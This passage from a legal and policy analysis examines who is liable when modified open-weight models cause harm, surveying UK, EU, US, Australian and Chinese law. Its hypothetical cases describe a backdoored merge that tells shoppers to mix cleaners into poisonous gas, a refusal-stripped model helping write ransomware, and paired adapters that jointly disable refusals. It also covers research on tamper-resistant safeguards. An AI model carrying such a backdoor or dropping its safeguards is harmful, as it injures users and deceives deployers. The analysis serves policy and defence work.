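Pharos is part of the police. French criminal law punishes publishing a sexual montage of someone without their consent, including one made by AI. This law helps with a fake picture on a model's page but doesn't clearly cover an adapter that nobody has used yet. None of the three bodies appears to have announced a result by early December 2026.

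### Hosting in the UK and Australia

The UK's Online Safety Act regulates services on which users can encounter content that other users uploaded, if the service has enough of a connection to the UK. "Content" includes data of any description, so a hub for user-made models probably qualifies. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in 2024 that the Act also covers sites where users share their own chatbots. By the same logic, it covers Spaces. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

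Whether the hub must remove an abusive adapter is less clear. The Act explains when content made of "words, images, speech or sounds" counts as illegal, but a table of weights is none of these, and the Act does not name model files. A regulator could argue that the definition should follow the criminal law, which will soon make it illegal to possess some of these files. A hub could reply that Parliament was thinking of posts and pictures.

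Recent British measures mostly concern images.

- In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.
- Platforms must remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid report, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). The article describes the duty as already binding on the day after the Act became law, which was probably premature, since most of the Act needed a separate start date.
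- IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that more sites will have to compare uploads with hashes of known abuse images.
- Certain services must register with the National Crime Agency and report the child abuse content they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*.

These rules would cover an illegal sample picture on an adapter's page, but the hub could comply by deleting the picture and leaving the adapter online. Wiggin points to a possible remedy in the 2026 Act. The Act lets ministers make regulations to reduce the harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit priority offences, the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious. Ministers could use this power to give hubs duties about models.

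The same Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to run, maintain or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. This fits the operator of an archive of abusive adapters, but not the operator of a general hub that an offender misuses, who lacks that intention. This offence had no start date in late August either.

Australia has the most direct rule. Its industry standard for online services, in force since December 2024, has a category for platforms that distribute AI models. Hugging Face now requires uploaders to take steps against child abuse and pro-terror material because of this standard. The regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The standard names the kind of service it covers, so applying it doesn't depend on whether weights are speech or images. However, it covers only the most serious material, so it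 doesn't help an adult whose face an adapter can reproduce.

### Hosting in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that remove material in good faith, but it does not require them to remove anything. A hub can therefore usually keep or delete a user's model without facing a lawsuit over that choice.

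This protection fits a page of downloadable weights well, because the weights are information that a user provided and the hub only stores and displays them. This is equally true of adapters, merges and repacks. However, courts have allowed some claims about a service's own design. A victim could argue that Hugging Face designed its search, recommendations or reporting system badly, though courts disagree about when such a claim is really about the content.

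Section 230 protection is more doubtful for Spaces because the hub's own computers may produce the image. The law doesn't protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Hugging Face could argue that one user wrote the application, another supplied the photograph and request, and it only provided neutral computing power. A victim could reply that the fake nude didn't exist until Hugging Face's machines made it. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and a court could distinguish between a Space the company merely hosts and one it promotes or funds.

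Section 230 also protects users who pass on other people's information. A redistributor who converts a model to another format could invoke it, since conversion isn't meant to change what the model does. Someone who merges models has a much weaker claim, because merging creates new weights. The person who trained an adapter has no claim for their own work. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal prosecution.

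The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person, including realistic AI fakes, without that person's consent. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required websites that mainly offer user-generated content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements on websites.

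Hugging Face probably counts as such a website, although its lawyers could argue that Congress did not mean to cover a store of software and data. But the duty applies to a "visual depiction", and an adapter is not one. If an adapter's page shows a fake nude of a woman, she can have the picture removed within two days, but the file used to make it may stay. Congress could close this gap by extending the duty to files made to produce such pictures of an identifiable person. Uploaders would then need a way to contest claims, because a model is harder to judge than a picture and the current deadline leaves little time.

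### What people make with the file

Laws about output apply whether someone made the image with an adapter, a merge or a repack, or by hand. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*, new UK offences took effect on February 6, 2026 for creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one.

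The ban on requests matters for sites where users post bounties. A person in England who offers money for a fake nude of a colleague can commit an offence even if nobody accepts. An adapter of the colleague is a tool for making images, so prosecutors would have to show that offering money for one amounts to requesting the image, or use another offence.

Uploaders sometimes break these laws themselves, for example by generating sample pictures to advertise an adapter. Otherwise the offender is the user, who may be anonymous and in another country. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity, platform data and international borders can hinder British prosecutions over images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok runs on a company's servers, so there may be a record of the request. Someone who generates the picture on their own computer leaves no such record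 with any company, and investigators may have no evidence until the picture spreads.

### Laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only a person who used or intends to use that much computation is a frontier developer. The 50-million-token adapter described earlier took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so reaching the threshold would take about 42 million such adapters.

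California law counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total training computation, so an adapted version of a model that already exceeds 10²⁶ operations could also be a frontier model. But the hobbyist who adapted it wouldn't be a frontier developer, because someone else did nearly all the computation. Merging and repackaging involve no training, so they don't add to the total.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. They must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but in practice this duty ends when they release the weights openly. They can still discuss the removal of safeguards in their risk assessments, but they have no duty to follow up on every derivative.

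New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't cover ordinary modifiers, redistributors or hubs either. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which leading developers submit new models for safety checks before release. Open-source models fall outside it, as 商傳媒 reported in September, and no federal policy required developers to build specific safeguards into their models. Even if the framework covered open models, the checks would apply to the version the developer releases, and someone could remove that version's safeguards a day later.

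In April 2026, members of the House attended a demonstration of safety-stripped models, after which Representative Andy Ogles spoke of "the black market". NPR pointed out that people get these models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. A law against an illicit trade would miss files that people share openly and free of charge. It is unclear whether any bill introduced since the demonstration deals with these models specifically.

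A bill could copy the British approach and punish people who make or adapt a model for a particular serious crime. Such a bill would leave out general uncensored models, which some people would see as the main gap. A law against removing refusals would cover those models, but it would also apply to security researchers and writers of adult fiction, and it would have to define how much a model must refuse. The British approach is the better starting point because a jury can assess a stated plan to write ransomware more easily than a percentage of refused requests.

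### China

China regulates AI services more closely than model files. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to serve the public in mainland China. They exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public. A company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's merged model is responsible for what the chatbot produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm.

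Under a technical document from 2024, companies that build on someone else's foundation model are to use one already registered with the authorities. An anonymous merge is unlikely to qualify, and it is unclear whether an adapter or a repack inherits its base model's registration. The measures also do not specify whether someone who only uploads weights provides a service. The natural reading is that the uploader does not provide one until someone runs the model for the public.

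ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, has to act against content that Chinese law prohibits, including on the pages that describe models. Chinese law also requires people who publish online to register with their real identity, so the hub can usually connect an upload to a person, even if other users see only a pseudonym. This makes enforcement easier than on Hugging Face, but it puts anyone whose model the authorities dislike for political reasons at serious risk.

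Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, forbid supplying tools for maliciously removing or forging the labels. An adapter made to produce images without the required label might break this rule, but an ordinary safety-stripped model would not. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 warns that flaws in open models can spread to models built on them, but it is guidance that uploaders have no duty to follow.

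### The laws side by side

The table shows whether each law imposes duties on an actor, or makes their conduct an offence, because of a model file or a service built on one. Section 230 is last because "covered" there means protected from lawsuits.

| Law | Modifier | Redistributor | Hub | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on child-abuse image generators, with no start date in late August 2026 | Covered | Covered, with a defence if unaware | Covered once it knows | Covered |
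| UK ban on nudification tools, start date unclear | Disputed for adapters | Disputed for adapters | Disputed | Covered |
| UK and EU laws on hacking tools | Covered in the UK if meant for crime; disputed in the EU | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Texas ban on systems for abuse images and deepfakes | Disputed | Disputed | Not covered | Covered if that is the sole intent |
| EU Digital Services Act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
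| UK Online Safety Act | Not covered | Not covered | Disputed for model files | Disputed |
| Australian standard for online services | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered for some high-risk services |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered for models, only for images | Not covered |
| Laws on making or sharing intimate images | Disputed, unless they make images themselves | Not covered | Not covered | Disputed |
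| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US voluntary testing framework | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chinese rules on AI services and online content | Disputed | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| US Section 230, as protection | Not covered | Disputed | Covered for files, disputed for Spaces | Disputed |

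## Deciding who answers when a shared derivative causes harm

A person harmed by a merged model can sue for compensation even if no regulator or prosecutor has power over the people who made it. To choose a defendant, the claimant has to separate three questions:

- Who caused the harmful behaviour?
- Who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost?
- Whom can a court order to pay or to stop?

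If a badly wired kettle starts a fire, the manufacturer usually caused the harm, could have prevented it most cheaply, and is the easiest party to find. With a merged model, a stranger may have caused the behaviour, the company using the model may have had the cheapest way to prevent the harm, and the hub may be the easiest party to find. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who is liable for harm from an adapter, merge or repack, so lawyers have to predict how existing rules will apply.

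### Negligence

In English and American law, someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused the damage. Other countries have similar fault-based rules.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a test that catches only some defects, skipping it is careless if

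cost of the test < probability of harm × loss × share of defects the test catches

Suppose a merge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor that will cost someone $5 million, and a test for backdoors costs $2,000. If the test catches 80% of backdoors, it prevents an expected loss of $4,000, so a company that skips it is careless. If it catches only 10%, the expected loss it prevents is only $500, and skipping it is reasonable. The worse the available detectors are, the harder it is to prove that a company should have used one. A company that skipped the test may still have been careless in other ways, such as letting the model make payments without approval.

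Causation is often the harder part, because courts tend to treat another person's deliberate crime as the real cause unless the defendant should have foreseen it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act doesn't compensate victims.

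### Product liability

Under product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that anyone was careless. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed in May 2025 against the chatbot company Character.AI and against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision. The ruling gives some support to claims against the developer of a base model, but Google had much closer ties to Character.AI than a developer has to a stranger who downloads its weights.

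The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't count by themselves. A woman depicted in a fake nude has no claim under the directive for the invasion of her privacy, though she might have one for a psychological illness it caused. A company that loses money because of a backdoor has no claim under the directive.

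The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and uploading it to an open repository doesn't make the activity commercial. Charging for the software does make it commercial, as does collecting personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. Some merges have licences too restrictive to count as open source, but their makers usually aren't liable either, because the directive covers only products supplied commercially. A company that builds a volunteer's software into its own product is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteer is not.

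It is less clear whether product liability covers companies that give models away. Supply can be commercial even when it is free, and Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog post by an Austrian software maker, that the business setting probably matters more than the price. On that view, a free model that promotes a developer's paid services could be covered.

The directive may also not cover an adapter on its own. It excludes information, such as e-books and "the mere source code of software", and a court could regard a file of weights as either information or a software component. Once a company loads the adapter into a chatbot, however, the chatbot is clearly a product.

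### When a modifier counts as the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, is liable as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
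2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Neither condition mentions training compute. A company that sells a model after editing out its refusals could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, even if the edit took minutes.

The word "foresee" creates a problem because removing refusals is so predictable that a careful base developer will list it in its risk assessment, and the change may then fail the first condition. The seller could still count as a manufacturer because it developed the product it sells, but the wording should not give its lawyers room to argue otherwise.

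The original developer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes any it authorised. A claimant could argue that an Apache 2.0 licence authorises every modification. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that a manufacturer doesn't consent to adding a component merely by making it possible or not forbidding it. Courts should take the same approach to licences, because otherwise developers would have a reason to write prohibitions that hardly anyone reads.

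### Proof and national law

A court can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If proving a defect or its effect is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the claimant only has to show that the defect or effect is likely. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works internally. A disclaimer in a licence has no effect on an injured person's claim.

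A company can defend itself by proving that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Existing detectors are limited, so courts could reasonably disagree about whether a particular backdoor was discoverable. Countries will also differ on whether they allow this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it for most products.

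A directive generally gives people no rights against private companies until their country turns it into national law. In August, the law firm Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states had finished doing this: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which appeared in the official gazette on October 27, Januschewsky reports. Austria still had no government bill on December 4. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules.

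### A backdoored merge in a shop's chatbot

A German retailer runs a chatbot that gives advice on cleaning. The chatbot uses a volunteer's merge of two fine-tunes, which a stranger repackaged. One of the fine-tunes has a backdoor, so whenever a customer mentions a certain brand in a question, the chatbot recommends mixing two cleaners that give off poisonous gas when combined. In January 2027 a customer follows the advice and damages his lungs.

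| Actor | Knew of the danger | Could have prevented it | Benefit | Reachable | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | No | Hardly | Publicity | Yes | Not liable, since the defect came later |
| Maker of the backdoored parent | Yes | Easily | Whatever the sabotage achieved | Probably not | Liable for deliberate harm |
| Merger | No | Partly, by testing | Reputation | Perhaps, through the hub | Exempt from product liability as a volunteer; weak negligence claim |
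| Redistributor | No | Hardly | Reputation | Perhaps, through the hub | As for the merger |
| Hub | No, unless someone reported it | Partly, by screening | Traffic | Yes | Probably not liable before a report |
| Retailer | No | Partly, by testing and filtering answers | Sales | Yes | Liable as the chatbot's manufacturer |

The retailer will probably have to compensate the victim, even though the attacker caused the behaviour. Under the directive, a third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. A manufacturer that has paid can try to recover the money from other liable businesses, but there may be none here, because volunteers made the merge and the repack.

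This is harsh on the retailer but defensible, because the retailer chose a file whose history it didn't know and used it to earn money. It could also have blocked advice to mix cleaning products without finding the backdoor.

If the person who made the merge had sold it, they could be liable too. Someone who modifies a product has a defence if the defect lies in a part that the modification didn't affect. But a merge blends its parents' changes throughout the model, so its maker would struggle to point to an unaffected part.

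A court could order the retailer to switch off the chatbot and the hub to remove the files, but neither order would affect copies on other people's computers.

### A safety-stripped model used in a crime

A man downloads a free model that doesn't refuse requests and runs it at home. It helps him write ransomware that locks a clinic's computers, and a patient dies because her treatment comes too late.

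| Actor | Knew of the danger | Could have prevented it | Benefit | Reachable | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | Yes | Completely | Ransom | Only if police identify him | Criminally and civilly liable; may have no money |
| Base developer | Knew that people remove refusals | Partly, through training data or a staged release | Publicity and customers | Yes | Probably not liable |
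| Modifier | Knew the model would not refuse | Partly, by not publishing it | Reputation | Perhaps, through the hub | Exempt from product liability as a volunteer; uncertain in negligence |
| Redistributor | Probably, from the label | Hardly, if other copies exist | Reputation | Perhaps, through the hub | As for the modifier |
| Hub | Knew what kind of model it was | Partly, by restricting it | Traffic | Yes | Probably not liable; protected by US hosting law |

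Product liability fits poorly because the model did what its page advertised. In a negligence case against the modifier, the family would argue that anyone who gives strangers such a model should expect it to be used in crimes. The modifier would probably rely on Weidmann's argument that AI models are tools.

The family would then have to show that this model made a difference. The only record of the conversation may be on the offender's computer, and he might have found the same help elsewhere. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing services that terrorists also used. That case was about a specific anti-terrorism law, but a hub would cite it in its defense.

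Good backups may have been the cheapest way to prevent the harm. With them, the clinic might have recovered in time, whatever software the offender used.

The family would be in a better position if the man had used a paid service running the stripped model. The operator would be a business with customer records, and a court could order it to stop running the model.

### Two adapters that are harmful only together

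A tutoring company takes a storytelling adapter and a maths adapter from two accounts, tests each one separately, and then loads both into its chatbot. Together they stop the model from refusing harmful requests, like the pair in the *Colluding LoRA* experiments. The chatbot tells a 14-year-old how to make a firework, which injures her hand.

| Actor | Knew of the danger | Could have prevented it | Benefit | Reachable | Likely legal position |
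|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | No | Hardly | Publicity | Yes | Not liable |
| Makers, if they planned it | Yes | Easily | Whatever the attack achieved | Probably not | Liable for deliberate harm |
| Makers, if they did not | No | Hardly, since neither knew of the other | Reputation | Perhaps, through the hub | Not liable |
| Hub | No | Hardly, given the number of pairs | Traffic | Yes | Probably not liable |
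| Tutoring company | No | Easily, by testing the pair | Fees | Yes | Liable as the chatbot's manufacturer |

If two strangers made the adapters in good faith, neither did anything wrong, and the company created the danger by combining them. This case is hypothetical, since the researchers trained their pair to work together.

The company could have prevented the injury cheaply, because testing the one combination it used costs no more than testing one adapter. Having tested the adapters separately would do little to help it in a negligence case. In a product liability case, a court must consider how a product will be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. Predictable misuse by children also counts. If one adapter's page recommended the other, that would be strong evidence against a commercial maker.

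If the girl had loaded both adapters on her own computer, there would be no company to sue, and nobody would owe her anything unless someone had planned the attack.

### What published frameworks ask of each role

Voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides up the work of preventing such harms. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) and its 2024 supplement on generative AI recommend that each organisation record who is responsible for which risk, monitor the pre-trained models it relies on, and plan for failures in third-party components. Most of this work falls to the deployer. A 2025 NIST draft on the misuse of powerful models also covers others in the supply chain, including those who host and adapt models.

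The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* in 2024. The document gives separate tasks to model providers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application developers. It fits uploads on a hub better than NIST's framework does because it gives tasks to people other than the deployer.

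Neither framework requires anyone to pay compensation, and an anonymous hobbyist has little reason to follow either. Courts may still use them as evidence of what a careful company does. The Texas AI law also gives some protection to defendants who substantially comply with NIST's supplement on generative AI.

### Should base developers have to plan for modification?

A base developer has more money and knowledge than most people further down the chain, and one improvement to its model can benefit thousands of derivatives. These are good reasons to require the developer to test, before release, how easily others can remove the model's safeguards. How much the developer can do about the results depends on two lines of research.

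One approach is to build tamper-resistant models, whose safeguards are meant to survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that small changes to the fine-tuning setup could defeat it.

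Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons and found that models with 6.9 billion weights still resisted learning it after 300 million tokens of training intended to teach it to them. By the usual rule of thumb, that training takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about seven hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, so computing power is a small obstacle. An attacker may find it harder to collect the missing text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

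Filtering suits narrow subjects such as biological weapons. It would do much less against the ransomware, because a model that learns to program well also learns much of what it needs to write malware.

The other line of research tries to make models "unmergeable". Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, start from the fact that merging usually changes the strength of each adapter. Averaging two adapters, for example, applies each at half strength. Their method, TRAP², trains an adapter to work at full strength and fail at any other. Training minimises

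score = L(1) − λ × w(s) × L(s)

where L(s) is the model's error with the adapter at strength s, λ sets how much the protection counts, and w(s) is normally 1/s. Take s = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. An ordinary adapter with errors of 0.2 at full strength and 0.3 at half strength scores 0.2 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.14. One with errors of 0.2 and 3.0 scores −0.4. The lower score wins, so training favours the adapter that breaks when someone merges it.

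On eight image-recognition tasks, protected and ordinary adapters both averaged 88.1% accuracy when used alone. Merging one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones by simple addition gave an average accuracy of 23.1%, compared with 48.3% when no adapter was protected and 42.5% for the base model alone. Retraining on suitable examples raised the protected merge only to 45.5%, compared with 56.9% for the unprotected one. Another recovery method raised them to 49.2% and 73.8% respectively. Pairs of maths adapters for a Llama model also failed when merged. Two earlier defences did worse on adapters, as one barely affected merging and the other ruined the adapters even when used alone.

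These results are impressive, but they address a different problem from the three cases. The attacker in the chatbot case wants people to merge the backdoored parent, so they would not protect it. The ransomware author's model needed no merging, because people can edit out refusals directly. TRAP² mainly helps honest modifiers who don't want others to reuse their work. It also damages the ordinary adapters in a merge, so a vandal could sabotage other people's merges by uploading protected files without saying so. Jang and colleagues recommend labelling protected files clearly.

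The objection to a strict duty on developers is that they cannot control a file after release. If a court held them liable for every foreseeable removal of safeguards, many would stop publishing weights, and users would lose the harmless derivatives too. It is more sensible to require developers to test, publish the results and filter the most dangerous material. A developer that met this duty should not be liable for what others do later.

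### Should hubs have a duty of care?

A hub sees every upload and can stop downloads from a page within minutes, so it is well placed to limit harm once somebody reports it. It also has an address and money, which many uploaders lack.

The Product Liability Directive applies to hubs only in narrow circumstances. A platform that only connects traders and consumers is liable for a defective product if it lets them conclude contracts, presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform supplied it, and fails to name a responsible business in the EU within a month of being asked. Free downloads from a volunteer's page rarely meet these conditions.

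A broad duty could lead hubs to remove too much. A hub earns almost nothing from a single hobbyist's adapter, so even a small risk of a lawsuit would give it reason to delete the adapter. Removal may also move the activity elsewhere. NPR reports that Weidmann is working to keep his refusal-removing tool available in case hubs take down models like those it makes.

A duty of care should therefore cover the hub's procedures, making it liable if it ignores a credible report, fails to run basic malware scans or leaves up a file it knows is dangerous. A hub that met this duty would not be liable for an undetected backdoor or an untested pair of adapters, so the first people harmed by a new file would still get no compensation from it.

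### Should deployers have to investigate what they use?

In the chatbot and tutoring cases, the deployer chose the files, knew how customers would use them and earned the money. It could also test the finished combination, which nobody else had seen. These are strong reasons to make the deployer pay first, as the directive does for injuries.

Deployers currently pay too little attention to where models come from. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 25.0% of developers who use other people's models named disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, compared with 48.8% of those who publish models. Liability would give deployers a financial reason to care, and their insurers might demand records.

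A small company can take every reasonable precaution and still miss a backdoor. If the backdoor causes injury, it is fair to make the company pay anyway, because the customer had even less chance of finding the defect. For financial losses, where negligence or contract law applies, a documented investigation should protect the company from liability, because otherwise companies would gain little by being careful.

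Due diligence by deployers does nothing to stop people who misuse models they run at home. The ransomware author deployed the model himself, so there was no separate deployer to investigate him.

### Should uploaders have to identify themselves?

If hubs checked uploaders' identities, a victim could sue the attacker who made the backdoored parent, and the retailer could try to recover what it paid. Attackers would also find it harder to return under a new name. Under the directive, the three-year limit on starting a claim begins only when the victim knows, or should know, who is responsible. But claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, so an attacker who stays anonymous that long can escape liability permanently.

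Most uploaders have done nothing wrong, however, and some have good reasons to hide their names, such as living under a government that dislikes their work. Determined attackers would use stolen or borrowed identities. Identifying a hobbyist also doesn't establish that the hobbyist is liable or can pay damages.

A hub could limit these drawbacks by requiring verified identities only from accounts that sell models or reach a large audience. It could keep the names private unless a court orders their release. This would help little with a new account whose first upload contains a backdoor, though the hub could keep first uploads from new accounts out of its rankings.

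### Harms that leave nobody to pay

The table shows each proposal applied to the three kinds of harm, assuming that the ransomware author has no money and that someone at home loads two innocently made adapters.

| Proposal | Backdoored merge in a company's chatbot | Free stripped model used in a crime | Harmful pair loaded at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current EU law | Company pays for injuries; perhaps nobody for purely financial loss | Nobody able to pay | Nobody |
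| Duties on base developers | The same | Developer, if it skipped a required test or filter that would have mattered | Usually nobody |
| Duty of care for hubs | Hub too, if it ignored a report | Hub, if it ignored a report about that model | Nobody before a first report |
| Due diligence by deployers | Company also pays for financial loss if it was careless | Nobody able to pay | Nobody |
| Identified uploaders | Attacker too, if the identity is genuine | Modifier is reachable but may owe nothing | Makers are reachable but owe nothing |

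Even combined, the proposals would leave victims without compensation when everyone who can be reached has acted carefully, or when the file spread privately without passing through a hub. The directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for people harmed by defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. It recommends funding these schemes from sources other than public revenue.

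A levy on companies that sell AI services could fund such a scheme. These companies profit from the same technology, and each would pay far less than the cost of a single large claim. But careful companies would subsidise careless ones, and the scheme would not stop anyone from uploading harmful files. The scheme would also need broader rules than the directive's to help the dead patient's family, because a model that works as advertised may not count as defective.
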